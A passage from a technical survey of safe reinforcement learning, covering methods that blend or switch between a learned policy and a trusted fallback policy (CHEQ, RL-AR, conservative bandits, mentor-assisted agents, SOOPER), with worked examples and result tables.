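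CORE and Bayesian Controller Fusion learned about as fast as the single-update version and reached similar returns, but with them the car left the track considerably more often. The 20-update version did better than both on every measure and averaged fewer than 20 failures per training run.

Besides the uncertainty-based weight, the number of updates and the weight input contributed to this result. Twenty updates per step also greatly reduced failures for a learner without any base policy, presumably because a learner that improves sooner spends less time driving badly. Adding the weight input to CORE raised the return and reduced failures, and adding it to Bayesian Controller Fusion allowed a setting with about the same return and fewer failures. The original versions of both methods also ran at settings chosen for stable learning and high return, which gave the learned policy nearly full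 control most of the time. CHEQ still had the best combination of return and failures after the team tried several settings for the other methods.

CHEQ's own settings mattered less. Lowering *u*<sub>max</sub>, so that the base policy takes over sooner, led to fewer failures and a slightly lower return. For the first 5,000 steps, a fixed rule kept the learned policy's weight low whatever the critics predicted, so the earliest protection didn't depend on the uncertainty estimate.

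The team then tested ten trained models per method on ten new tracks without further training, for 100 runs per method. The base policy alone finished every run. CHEQ finished 97% of runs with one update per step and 95% with 20, and drove notably faster than the base policy. The other learning methods often failed.

In CHEQ's few failures, the uncertainty estimate worked: the critics disagreed and most of the control passed to the base policy, but the car still left the track. A likely reason is that the learned policy had entered the curves faster than the base policy would have, since the base policy never aims for more than 8 m/s. Its designers had also weakened its braking at high speeds, to avoid violent braking when it takes over in a curve. The failures support Garcelon and colleagues' warning about states that the base policy would never have reached by itself.

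### Letting the critic choose the weight

In *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems* (2024), Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues use no uncertainty estimate. Their method, RL-AR, trains a small network to choose the weight that gives the mixed action the highest predicted value:

$$\beta(s) = \arg\max_{\beta \in [0,1]} \mathbb{E}\left[Q\big(s,\ \beta a_b + (1-\beta)\, a_{\pi}\big)\right]$$

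Here β is the base policy's weight, so it equals 1 − λ. This is a continuous version of the value-comparison rule. Training starts with β close to 1 in every state, and the network lowers β in a state as the learned policy improves there.

The rule can avoid the bad average in the obstacle example. If the critic assigns a low value to steering straight into the obstacle, the best weight is at one end of the range, where a single policy steers. But this depends on the critic, and critics often overrate actions that are rare in their training data. Tian and colleagues argue that β changes slowly in rarely visited states because few training examples come from them. This is plausible, but a single network sets β for all states, so training in common states can also change it in rare ones.

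The base policy is a model predictive controller. At each step, it uses an approximate model of the system to plan several steps ahead, choosing only from plans that stay within the safety limits. The team tested the method on four simulated tasks: controlling blood sugar with insulin alone, controlling it with insulin and a second hormone, running a chemical reactor, and balancing a pole on a cart. An episode counted as a failure if the system crossed a safety limit, such as dangerously low blood sugar. The table gives the number of failures in the first 100 training episodes, averaged over five runs.

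| Method | Insulin | Two hormones | Reactor | Cart and pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-AR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Base controller alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual policy on the same controller | 7.8 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| SEditor | 6.8 | 74.6 | 97.2 | 17.4 |
| Constrained policy optimization | 8.0 | 72.4 | 100 | 21.8 |
| SAC | 19.0 | 59.4 | 99.2 | 93.6 |

SEditor and constrained policy optimization are safe-learning methods that start without a base policy and must experience failures to learn what to avoid. The fairest comparison is with the residual policy, which used the same controller. It failed several times in every task because nothing reduced the size of its corrections while it was untrained.

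The controller alone never failed either, so RL-AR's advantage over it is better performance with no loss of safety. After training, RL-AR's return was well above the controller's in all four tasks. It also beat SAC's in three of them and came close in the fourth, the cart task, where RL-AR scored −0.27 and SAC scored −0.24.

RL-AR's safety depends on the accuracy of the controller's model. Tian and colleagues varied two properties of the simulated patient while leaving that model unchanged. RL-AR had no failures when the differences were moderate. It failed only when one property was at most 3/8 of the value in the model and the other at most 6/16. In the worst cases, all 100 episodes failed. In a few milder cases, RL-AR failed one to ten times before the learned policy began to correct the controller. The controller caused these failures, so giving it more influence would have made the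 results worse.

### Mixing on a real robot

More recently, Cramer, Jäschke and Trimpe (2025), in *CHEQ-ing the Box*, used CHEQ to train a physical robot arm to polish a curved, 3D-printed bridge. The tool had to press with a force of 5 newtons while moving at 5 cm per second. The base policy followed the path with fixed, untuned stiffness settings. The learned policy could change both the arm's movement and its stiffness.

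In simulation, they compared CHEQ with two versions of SAC. A failure meant that the arm broke a limit on force, speed, position or orientation. CHEQ had 56 failures during training. SAC without enforced limits learned the task but had more than 6,000. SAC with the same limits as CHEQ learned very little, because each violation ended the episode and random exploration rarely got far along the path. The base policy guided CHEQ along the whole path from the start, so CHEQ could practise every part.

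The real arm learned to polish well in eight hours, with five failures. A failure meant violating the limits the team set to prevent damage, not actual damage. The arm's return passed the base policy's after about 6,500 steps. The team tested no other method on the real robot, so we can't tell from the count how many failures mixing prevented.

The learned policy's weight on the real arm stayed at about 0.2, so the trained system was still mostly the base policy. In simulation, the weight eventually rose to 1. Longer training on the real arm didn't help. Because the learner takes the weight as an input, the return dropped whenever the weight rose to a level the learner had rarely experienced, until it had practised there.

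The real arm also had a problem that had not appeared in simulation. Early in training, the critics' disagreement varied greatly from one step to the next. The weight and the arm's stiffness varied with it, so the tool chattered against the surface, which made the force sensor noisier. Cramer and colleagues solved this by averaging the uncertainty over ten steps. The robot takes at most 20 steps per second, so the average covers at least half a second, and the weight responds more slowly to a sudden danger. They also chose stricter uncertainty limits, which kept the learned policy's weight low for longer. They state that CHEQ offers no theoretical guarantee of safety.

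Hard switches can chatter too. *A Timer-Based Hybrid Supervisor for Robust, Chatter-Free Policy Switching* (de Priester and Sanfelice, 2025) considers systems that switch between learned policies by comparing their predicted values. When the values are almost equal, a little measurement noise can reverse the comparison repeatedly. The paper adds a timer that makes the system stay with each policy for a minimum time. As with averaging the uncertainty, the smoother behaviour is less safe if the delay also applies to the fallback, because the base policy may then take over too late.

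## How fallback limits exploration

Handing control to the fallback policy whenever the learner is uncertain protects the system, but it also keeps the learner from getting the experience that would reduce its uncertainty. In the worst case, the learned policy never takes over, even if it would do much better. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) call this a "chicken-and-egg problem" in *Conservative Bandits*.

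### A gate that never opens

Suppose a delivery robot can take two routes. The base policy always takes the known route, which is worth 5 per trip. Nobody has tried the other route, which is worth 8. The robot has five critics, and a learner-confidence gate allows an action only if the standard deviation of their predictions is below 1. For the known route, all five predict about 5. For the new one, they predict 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14. The mean of 8 is correct, but the standard deviation is 4.2, so the gate blocks the new route and the robot takes the known one.

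That trip gives the critics another example of the known route and none of the new one. Their predictions for the new route stay about as far apart as before, so the robot takes the known route the next day too. After 100 trips, it has earned 500 instead of 800. A few trips on the new route would settle the disagreement, but the gate blocks them. Removing the gate would be unsafe, because the critics could have made the same five predictions if the new route ended in a canal.

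The other switching rules can get stuck too. A base-confidence gate with a constant threshold may never let the learner correct the base policy on its usual route, because the base policy is confident there. This is why Dodeja and colleagues' constant threshold brought so little improvement. A value-comparison gate would open in this example because the critics' mean of 8 is more than 5, but it would stay shut if the mean were 4.

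The deadlock is less severe if experience carries over between situations. If the new route shares its first few streets with the known one, the critics learn about those streets anyway, and the robot can extend its range a little at a time.

### Four ways to open the gate

- The designer can relax the gate on a schedule. If the threshold starts at 1 and rises by 0.01 per trip, the robot tries the new route after about 325 trips. Nothing it learned in the meantime has made that trip any safer.
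- The designer can allow a limited loss. The robot may try the new route as long as its total earnings stay close to what the base policy would have earned.
- The robot can learn from the base policy's own data. This helps only if the base policy sometimes does something different. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* points out that learning from such data implicitly requires a base policy that explores enough. A base policy that takes the new route on one trip in 50 would supply about two examples per 100 trips.
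- The robot can explore inside a learned model, for example by planning a trip on a street map before driving it. Wendl and colleagues prove that their model-based agent can respect its cost budget throughout learning and still approach the best safe performance, provided the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable.

### Paying for exploration from a budget

Wu and colleagues calculate how allowing only a limited loss affects total reward in a multi-armed bandit. In this problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain rewards, and its choices don't affect later rounds. Their example is a company that wants to test new versions of its website without falling more than 10% behind its usual revenue at any time.

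After every round, the agent's total expected reward must be at least 1 − α times what the base option would have earned. The same constraint defines performance safety, but there it applies after every episode. The surplus above this minimum is the agent's exploration budget, which must never become negative. Each round with the base option adds αμ<sub>0</sub> to the budget, where μ<sub>0</sub> is that option's expected reward.

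For the delivery robot, μ<sub>0</sub> is 5. If α is 0.1, the robot must average at least 4.5 per trip, so each trip on the known route adds 0.5 to the budget. A trip on the new route could earn nothing and use up 4.5, so the robot takes the known route nine times before trying the new one. If that trip earns 8, the budget rises from 4.5 to 8, and every further trip on the new route adds 3.5. If it earns nothing, the budget returns to zero and the robot needs nine more trips on the known route before trying the new one again.

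The wait grows quickly as α shrinks:

| α | Added per ordinary trip | Needed for one trial | Ordinary trips before the trial | Reward lost by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 9 | 27 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 4.95 | 99 | 297 |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 4.995 | 999 | 2,997 |

The last column compares the known route with the new one, which would have earned 3 more on each trip. At α = 0, the robot can never take a risk, and the gate stays shut.

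The required budget also depends on the worst possible outcome. If the robot could lose 1,000 on the new route by falling into the canal, a trial at α = 0.1 needs a budget of 1,004.5, which takes 2,009 ordinary trips to build up. Wu and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that expected rewards lie between 0 and 1.

Rewards also vary from one trip to the next, so one trial is rarely enough to judge an option. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, keeps a confidence interval for each option's expected reward and proposes the option whose interval has the highest upper end. It then computes the budget pessimistically, using the lower ends for this option and all earlier experiments, and executes the proposal only if the budget would still not be negative. Uncertainty about an option's reward therefore makes the option more likely to be proposed but also more likely to fail the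 budget check.

Regret is the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. With *K* alternatives and *n* rounds, the regret of Conservative UCB is, with high probability, at most of order

$$\sqrt{nKL} + \frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0}$$

where *L* grows only logarithmically with *n*. An unconstrained algorithm pays the first term anyway, so the second is the price of the constraint. Halving α doubles that price, but it hardly grows with *n*, so the loss per round becomes negligible in a long run. Wu and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can meet the constraint without a regret of at least order *K*/(αμ<sub>0</sub>).

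A simpler method saves up the whole budget first and then explores freely. Its guarantee is worse because 1/(αμ<sub>0</sub>) multiplies the regret instead of adding to it. Exploring early leads to less regret because good discoveries add to the budget for further trials, as the robot's first trip on the new route did.

In a simulated test, the base option was worth 0.5, one alternative 0.6 and three others 0.4. With α = 0.1, Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as the unconstrained algorithm. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) shows that the unconstrained algorithm explores heavily at the beginning, when it can fall far below the required reward.

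*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) sets a stricter constraint by requiring the expected reward to stay close to the base policy's in every episode, so the agent can't use earlier good episodes to make up for a bad one. If each trip is an episode and its expected reward must be at least 4.5, the robot can't commit to a new route that might earn nothing. It could instead choose at random, taking the new route with a probability of 10%, because the expected reward is then at least 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The rule limits only the expected loss in each episode, so the robot may still earn nothing on a given trip.

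### When exploration changes the situation

In most control tasks, falling back to the base policy doesn't necessarily rebuild the budget, because exploration may already have led to a state where even that policy gets little reward.

Garcelon and colleagues address this with an algorithm called CUCRL2. It keeps a set of environment models that fit the data so far, and finds the policy that would do best in the most favourable of them. It then makes a pessimistic estimate of the total reward from this policy and all earlier ones. If the estimate still satisfies the 1 − α condition, the algorithm runs the new policy for a while; otherwise, it runs the base policy. It learns about the environment in both cases.

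Over *T* steps, the regret of CUCRL2 and the bound on its number of steps under the base policy both grow roughly as √*T*. The unconstrained algorithm's regret grows at the same rate. If training lasts 100 times longer, the bound grows about tenfold, so it falls about tenfold as a share of all steps. The bound has one term proportional to √*T*/α and another proportional to 1/α², so a smaller α raises it. If the task restarts after a fixed number of steps, the number of episodes under the base policy grows only logarithmically.

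Garcelon and colleagues tested CUCRL2 on a simulated inventory problem, where a manager decides each month how many items to order. The reward was profit, so the test concerns performance safety. The base policy earned 0.565 per step, and the best possible policy earned 0.603. CUCRL2 followed the base policy at first, then alternated between it and exploratory policies, and eventually behaved like the unconstrained algorithm. Smaller values of α delayed this transition. CUCRL2 never broke the constraint, while the unconstrained algorithm often did during the first 15,000 of 70,000 steps.

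The main theorem assumes an ergodic environment, in which no mistake is permanent. It therefore doesn't cover a robot that can wreck itself.

### Losses that no budget can cover

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call the difficulty with permanent mistakes the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it cannot tell which is which. No algorithm can guarantee a good result without an extra assumption or outside information, however accurate its uncertainty estimate is.

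In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) model an agent that sees an input and either acts or abstains. Abstaining always earns 0 and doesn't reveal what acting would have earned. Acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. They assume that acting earns a positive reward on one familiar input and that similar inputs have similar rewards, with the reward for acting changing by at most *L* per unit of distance between inputs.

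Suppose the reward is 0.5 in the familiar situation and *L* is 0.1. At a distance of 3 from it, acting earns at least 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so acting is safe. At a distance of 20, acting might lose 1.5, which the agent can perhaps tolerate as an experiment. At 10,000, it might lose almost 1,000. The algorithm therefore acts only within a limited distance of familiar situations, and stops acting in regions where the evidence shows that acting does harm.

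They prove that some caution of this kind is necessary. If the inputs' average distance from the familiar situation is infinite, an algorithm that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. If every input is very far from that situation, no algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee that its average regret approaches zero, because the agent has nowhere to start exploring without risking a large loss. When inputs come from one fixed distribution, the average regret of their algorithm does approach zero, although the bound worsens exponentially with the number of features.

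### Asking a mentor

An agent can also get the missing information from a mentor, meaning a person or trusted policy that chooses the action when asked. A good base policy can be the mentor. The agent learns from the mentor's choices without having to try every dangerous action itself.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) studies an idealized agent that assigns probabilities to many models of the world. The agent takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a level β, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result among them. Suppose the delivery robot gives a probability of 90% to a model in which the new route is worth 8, and 10% to one in which it is worth 0. With β = 0.85, the robot considers only the first model and takes the new route. With β = 0.95, it must consider both models, so the new route's worst-case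 value is 0 and the robot prefers the known route.

A pessimistic agent rarely explores, so the mentor has to explore for it. At each step, the agent samples one plausible model of the world and one of the mentor. It asks for help if the mentor would do sufficiently better in that world than the agent's worst-case estimate of its own performance, or if that estimate is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of asking approaches zero, and that in the limit the agent does at least as well as the mentor. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between a good and a mediocre action, the agent learns to choose the good one more than half of the time.

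They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that hasn't happened before. This covers disasters the designer never thought to specify, provided a program could recognize them within certain limits on time and memory. The proofs assume that the true world and the true mentor are among the agent's models. They don't show how quickly requests for help decline, and the computation is intractable except for very simple sets of models.

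Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, supply a rate. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that a reward of −*L* is possible, where *L* is large. Once it has learned to expect good rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and much to lose. A gate hands control to a mentor whenever the agent's predicted value falls to −1 or below. The expected number of steps on which this happens is at most

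$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{w}$$

where *w* is the probability that the agent initially gave to the true environment. With *L* = 100, γ = 0.9 and *w* = 0.001, this is about 6,900 steps, however long the agent runs.

Exploration needs more mentor help than safety does, so at step *t* the agent also starts a period of mentor control with probability *t*<sup>−1/3</sup>, even if nothing seems dangerous. With γ = 0.9, these periods take up at most about 35% of the first million steps and 5% of the first billion. Because they occur regardless of the agent's uncertainty, they keep it from relying only on what it already knows.

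A larger *L* protects against more complicated events, but each extra bit of program needed to describe an event doubles both the required *L* and the bound on safety requests. The agent also avoids new events even when they are harmless, and no computer can run the agent exactly.

### How often an agent must ask

Under a more practical rule, the agent asks a mentor for help when its current situation is far from earlier ones. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) analyses such a rule for tasks where each action has some probability of causing irreparable harm. The agent's goal is to get through all *T* steps almost as safely as the mentor would.

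They first prove that this is impossible in general if the share of steps on which the agent asks for advice must approach zero. Suppose there are two actions, and the situations form a line divided into 10,000 sections. A separate coin toss decides which action is safe in each section, so advice about one section reveals nothing about the others. The wrong action causes a catastrophe once in 40,000 times on average. An agent that guesses is wrong half the time, so over a million steps it would cause 12.5 catastrophes on average, and its chance of avoiding them all is about e<sup>−12.5</sup>, or 0.0004%. The mentor, who knows the safe action everywhere, would certainly avoid them all.

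The result changes if two assumptions both hold: the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn from examples, and advice for one situation is nearly as good in similar ones. The algorithm follows its best estimate of the mentor's policy, but queries the mentor if no nearby example shows the mentor taking the planned action. This gate uses distance to data but checks the action as well as the state. The algorithm also queries the mentor at random times, which can expose confident mistakes.

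With this algorithm, both the extra risk of catastrophe and the share of steps with a request approach zero. The decline can be extremely slow, however. If the situation has *n* features, the bound on the number of requests grows roughly as *T* to the power (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2). Ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives the following shares for a million steps:

| Features | Bound on requests | Share of a million steps |
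|---|---|---|
| 1 | *T*<sup>5/6</sup> | 10% |
| 2 | *T*<sup>9/10</sup> | 25% |
| 10 | *T*<sup>41/42</sup> | 72% |
| 23 | *T*<sup>93/94</sup> | 86% |

The can task in Dodeja and colleagues' experiments has 23 features. The theory puts an upper bound on how much help an agent needs, and a real robot might need far less because it usually visits a small part of its possible states. But the theory gives no reason to expect an agent with many features to stop needing help quickly.

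The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the result to agents whose actions affect later states, possibly permanently. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state. Many earlier guarantees measure performance only from the state the agent has reached, so a robot at the bottom of the canal would count as performing perfectly if nothing could get it out. Under similar assumptions, the average shortfall and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help again approach zero, without any resets.

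All of these guarantees are relative to the mentor's performance. If the mentor never takes the new route, the delivery robot can match the mentor and still earn 5 per trip forever. Plaut and colleagues mention a 2019 result by Kosoy in which the agent can approach the best possible reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. A base policy that helps the agent learn would therefore vary its behaviour within safe limits, but designers often choose one because it is predictable.

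### Measured over-caution and a repair

Over-caution also appears in systems without a base policy. A safety critic predicts future cost the way an ordinary critic predicts future reward, and the learner avoids actions with a high predicted cost. A conservative safety critic is designed to overestimate cost so that it doesn't miss dangers. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2025) argues that this can make almost everything look dangerous. The policy then has no signal for which direction is safer and stops improving.

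Their Uncertain Safety Critic concentrates the overestimation where the critic is uncertain. It calculates an uncertainty score *u* for each recorded state and action. The score is high if changing the prediction there would mean changing the network in ways that the other examples in the training batch say little about. The weight on the penalty that pushes cost estimates upward is

$$\tilde{u} = \log(1+u) \times \begin{cases} 2 & \text{if the predicted cost is above the batch average} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

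If *u* is 0, there is no extra pessimism. If *u* is 1, the weight is 0.69 for an action with a low predicted cost and 1.39 for one with a high predicted cost.

A second step, called refinement, is meant to reduce the uncertainty by moving the predicted costs of the most uncertain examples towards a weighted average of the costs of nearby examples, with closer ones counting more. If one neighbour at distance 1 has a cost of 0 and another at distance 3 has a cost of 4, the target is 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 4 = 1. A limit on each update prevents large changes. Refinement improves the critic without new experience, but it relies on costs changing smoothly, so a narrow hazard between two safe examples would get a low cost estimate.

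During execution, the system checks the predicted cost of each proposed action. If the cost is too high, the system generates random variations of the action and executes the one with the lowest predicted cost. This search serves as the fallback, instead of a trusted policy taking over.

Bethell and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks, with five training runs each. The table shows the average reward and cost per episode during training for four of the tasks. Cost measures breaches of safety constraints, such as driving into a hazard, so it directly measures simulated harm. The unconstrained learner ignores cost.

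| Task | Cost budget | Unconstrained: reward / cost | Conservative critic: reward / cost | Uncertain Safety Critic: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing buttons, 8 hazards | 5 | 6.20 / 9.50 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.02 |
| Pressing buttons, 14 hazards | 5 | 7.51 / 10.30 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 5 | −4.36 / 8.19 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
| Running below a speed limit | 0.1 | 5.71 / 21.82 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

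The paper's headline figure of about 40% fewer violations comes from the first row, where cost fell by 37% compared with the unconstrained learner. The conservative critic's cost was slightly lower there, but the difference is well within the spread between runs. The new method's advantage on that task is higher reward at a similar cost. It still exceeded the cost budget on both button tasks and on the running task.

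Refinement lowered cost on the button tasks, from 6.37 to 6.02 with 8 hazards and from 8.02 to 6.32 with 14. But on the running task, removing refinement raised reward from 3.76 to 6.64 and cost from 0.20 to 0.62, so the full method may still be more cautious than necessary there.

The clearest evidence of over-caution comes from ten test runs after training on the button tasks:

| Method | Success, 8 hazards | Cost | Success, 14 hazards | Cost |
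|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 90% | 71.4 | 100% | 31.3 |
| Automatically adjusted cost penalty | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Ordinary safety critic | 50% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Conservative safety critic | 70% | 7.9 | 80% | 14.1 |
| Uncertain Safety Critic | 100% | 15.9 | 100% | 13.6 |

The adjusted penalty produced a policy that did no harm but never pressed the right button. The Uncertain Safety Critic always finished the task, but its cost was about three times the budget. These results come from only ten runs, and the costs varied greatly between them.

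### Reporting failures against return

The most informative report plots the total number of failures during training against the final return, with one point for each method and setting. Both measures are needed because a robot can avoid failures by standing still or reach a high return by acting recklessly. A method is clearly worse than another if it has more failures and a lower return. If it has more failures but a higher return, the choice depends on how serious a failure is.

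Each method needs several points on the plot, because its settings determine how cautious it is. Wu and colleagues do this for regret by varying α across its whole range. In their racing experiments, Cramer and colleagues compare several settings of each method by return and by how often the car left the track. The plot should also include the base policy alone, to show what the system could achieve without any learning.

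Evaluations should report total failures, because averages per episode don't account for the length of training. A learner that averages 6 units of harm per episode over 1,000 episodes causes 6,000 units in total, while one that averages 8 but finishes learning in 400 episodes causes 3,200. The share of steps under the base policy is also worth reporting, since a system can have few failures simply because the learned policy rarely acted.

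When accidents are rare, there may be none in a test just by chance. If the true failure rate is 3% per episode, 100 independent episodes will include no failures about 5% of the time.

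## When fallback guarantees safety

Tests can easily miss rare accidents, so designers would like a proof that falling back keeps the system safe. An uncertainty threshold alone can't provide that proof, because it reflects how familiar the situation is, while safety depends on whether the fallback policy can still prevent an accident once it takes over.

Suppose a car's base policy brakes at 8 m/s², and the critics' disagreement crosses the threshold when an unfamiliar obstacle is 20 metres away. At 15 m/s, the car needs about 14 metres to stop, so it stops in time. At 20 m/s, it needs 25 metres and hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s. The gate worked correctly in both cases, but at 20 m/s the braking started too late. CHEQ's failures on new racetracks were similar. The car left the track even though most of the control had passed to the base policy.

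A guarantee therefore needs a check before each risky action: if the system takes this action, can the base policy still recover afterwards?

### Exploring only where recovery is possible

In 2017, Berkenkamp and colleagues proposed an early method for ensuring that an agent can return to a safe state after any exploratory action. A self-driving car, for example, should be able to return to driving at a reasonable speed in the middle of its lane. The agent explores only inside a policy's region of attraction, a set of states from which the policy always brings the system back to the safe state without leaving the set on the way.

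To find the region, they use a Lyapunov function *v*, which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. The energy of a physical system is often a good choice. If the policy lowers *v* at every step from every state where *v*(*s*) is at most some level *c*, the system can't leave that set of states, just as a ball that keeps losing energy can't roll out of a bowl.

The agent doesn't know exactly how the system will respond, so it uses a statistical model that predicts the next state, μ(*s*, *a*), with an uncertainty σ(*s*, *a*). The highest value that *v* could plausibly have after action *a* is

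$$u(s,a) = v(\mu(s,a)) + L\,\beta\,\sigma(s,a)$$

where *L* is the fastest rate at which *v* can change between states and β sets the width of the confidence interval. The agent may try the action only if *u*(*s*, *a*) is at most *c*.

Suppose *c* is 10 and the predicted value of *v* is 7. If the uncertainty term adds 2, the worst plausible value is 9 and the agent may act. If it adds 4, the worst plausible value is 11 and the fallback policy acts instead. But an uncertainty term of 4 would be acceptable if the predicted value were 5. The amount of uncertainty the agent can tolerate depends on how far the predicted value is below *c*, which a fixed uncertainty threshold doesn't take into account.

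Among the permitted actions, the agent prioritizes those with the most uncertain outcomes. Each measurement improves the model, and the agent then recomputes the policy and its region of attraction. The backup policy therefore improves too, whereas most gated systems keep their base policy fixed.

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the estimated region always lies inside the true region and no exploratory action takes the system out of it. After a finite number of measurements, the agent has also explored at least as much as an ideal agent that knew the effects of its safe actions to within a small error.

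A practical version of the method was tested on a simulated pendulum whose motor is too weak to recover it beyond a certain angle. The starting model assumed too low a mass and no friction, and the first policy worked only near the upright position. After 50 measurements, the safe region was considerably larger and the policy controlled the pendulum much better. The pendulum never fell, which is direct evidence that the method avoided failure in this test. However, the confidence intervals in this version covered each state separately rather than all states at once, which is weaker than the theorem requires.

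The method is hard to apply to larger systems because the agent must check the condition on *v* at every point of a grid. With 100 values per feature, the grid has 10,000 points for a pendulum's angle and speed, and would have 10<sup>46</sup> for the 23 features of the can task. Wendl and colleagues also point out that the method relies on someone resetting the system at every time step. Many tasks, such as loading a dishwasher, have no single state to return to.

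### SOOPER's fallback rule

SOOPER, the algorithm of Wendl and colleagues, does without a map of the safe states. The designer sets a cost budget *d* for each episode, and the gate checks whether the budget would still cover the base policy finishing the episode. Let *a*<sub>π</sub> be the learned policy's proposed action, *a*<sub>b</sub> the base action and *c*<sub><*t*</sub> the discounted cost so far. The gate executes

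$$a_t = \begin{cases} a_\pi & \text{if } c_{<t} + \gamma^t\, \bar{Q}_c(s_t, a_\pi) < d \\ a_b & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The term Q̄<sub>c</sub>(*s*, *a*) is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking action *a* now and following the base policy from then on.

Suppose the dishwasher robot has a budget of 10 units of damage, and ignore discounting. One episode could go like this:

| Step | Cost so far | Estimated cost of the proposed action | Estimated cost of the base policy afterwards | Sum | Policy that acts |
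|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 | learned |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | learned |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 11 | base |

At step 3, the gate rejects the proposed action because, although it would do little immediate damage, it would put the robot where even the base policy would do a lot. The check at step 2 had already shown that the base policy could finish from the current position with at most 5 more units of damage, so the total is at most 8. Each accepted action thus leaves enough of the budget for the base policy to take over at the next step.

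The proof requires that once the base policy takes over, it keeps control until the end of the episode. This is stricter than the gates in earlier sections, which can hand control back at the next step.

Unlike a gate based only on uncertainty, this one can reject a familiar action when the robot has used most of its budget and accept an unfamiliar one when plenty remains. The learned policy may enter states that the base policy would avoid, as long as the base policy could still get the robot out at an acceptable cost.

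### Turning uncertainty into cost

To be pessimistic, the agent could compute the base policy's cost in every model that fits the data and take the highest. This is intractable, so SOOPER uses the average model and adds a penalty for uncertainty at each step:

$$\bar{Q}_c(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \big(c(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\,\sigma(s_t,a_t)\big)\right]$$

The first action is *a*, and the base policy chooses the rest. If λ is large enough, this sum is at least the worst-case cost.

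Suppose the model predicts a total cost of 4 for an action followed by five steps under the base policy. If the total uncertainty over those steps is 0.5 and λ is 2, the estimate is 5. If the total uncertainty is 4, the estimate is 12, which exceeds the budget of 10 even at the start of an episode. The estimate includes uncertainty about steps the robot hasn't reached yet, so a car approaching ice on a familiar road gets a warning before it reaches the ice, if its model is uncertain about braking there.

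The value of λ in the proof is very cautious:

$$\lambda = \bar{C}\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{(1+\sqrt{n})\,\beta}{\sigma_\omega}$$

Here *n* is the number of state features, σ<sub>ω</sub> is the standard deviation of the environment's noise, and C̄ is an upper bound on the cost of one step. With C̄ = 1, γ = 0.99, *n* = 4, β = 2 and σ<sub>ω</sub> = 0.1, λ is 5,940. An uncertainty of just 0.002 in a single step would then add about 12 to the estimate and block the action. Wendl and colleagues treat λ as an adjustable setting in their experiments. When the task was to swing up a pole on a cart, larger values made the agent stay within its budget more consistently and reduced its performance only slightly.

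### Training in a simulation that ends at the fallback

The learned policy trains on imagined episodes inside the dynamics model, so its mistakes there cause no real damage. An imagined episode ends as soon as the gate would switch to the base policy, and the learner then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the base policy would have earned from that point.

If the base policy would earn a further 20 units of reward, staying within the budget is better when the learned policy can earn 35 without triggering the gate, and handing over is better when it can earn only 15. Because the gate is part of the simulation, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train the policy without a special method for handling constraints. This also removes the mismatch that affected Dodeja and colleagues' critic, which learned about corrections that the gate would have blocked.

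Wendl and colleagues ran the cart and race car tasks without these early endings. The learner got no signal that it was triggering the base policy, its costs stayed high, and it didn't reach the best safe performance. With the early endings, the robot called the base policy less often as training went on.

SOOPER also adds a bonus for uncertainty to the simulated reward *r̃*. The learned policy maximizes

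$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(\tilde{r}(s_t,a_t) + (\lambda_{\text{explore}} + \lambda_{\text{expand}})\,\sigma(s_t,a_t)\big)\right]$$

The same σ therefore increases both the penalty the gate applies to an action and the bonus the learner receives for exploring it. This addresses the problem of a gate that never opens. Suppose a shortcut has a true cost of 4, but a penalty of 8 raises the estimate to 12. The robot can't take the shortcut yet, but the bonus leads it to explore the most informative places it can reach safely, such as the entrance. If the data from there reduces the penalty to 5, the estimate falls to 9 and the gate opens.

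The agent explores for two reasons, each with its own weight. It looks for more reward among the policies it already knows are safe, and it tries to show that other policies are safe too. An agent that explored only for reward might never visit a low-reward region whose data would show that a much better route is safe.

### What the two theorems promise

The first theorem concerns safety. With probability at least 1 − δ, the executed policy π̄<sub>n</sub>, including any fallback, satisfies

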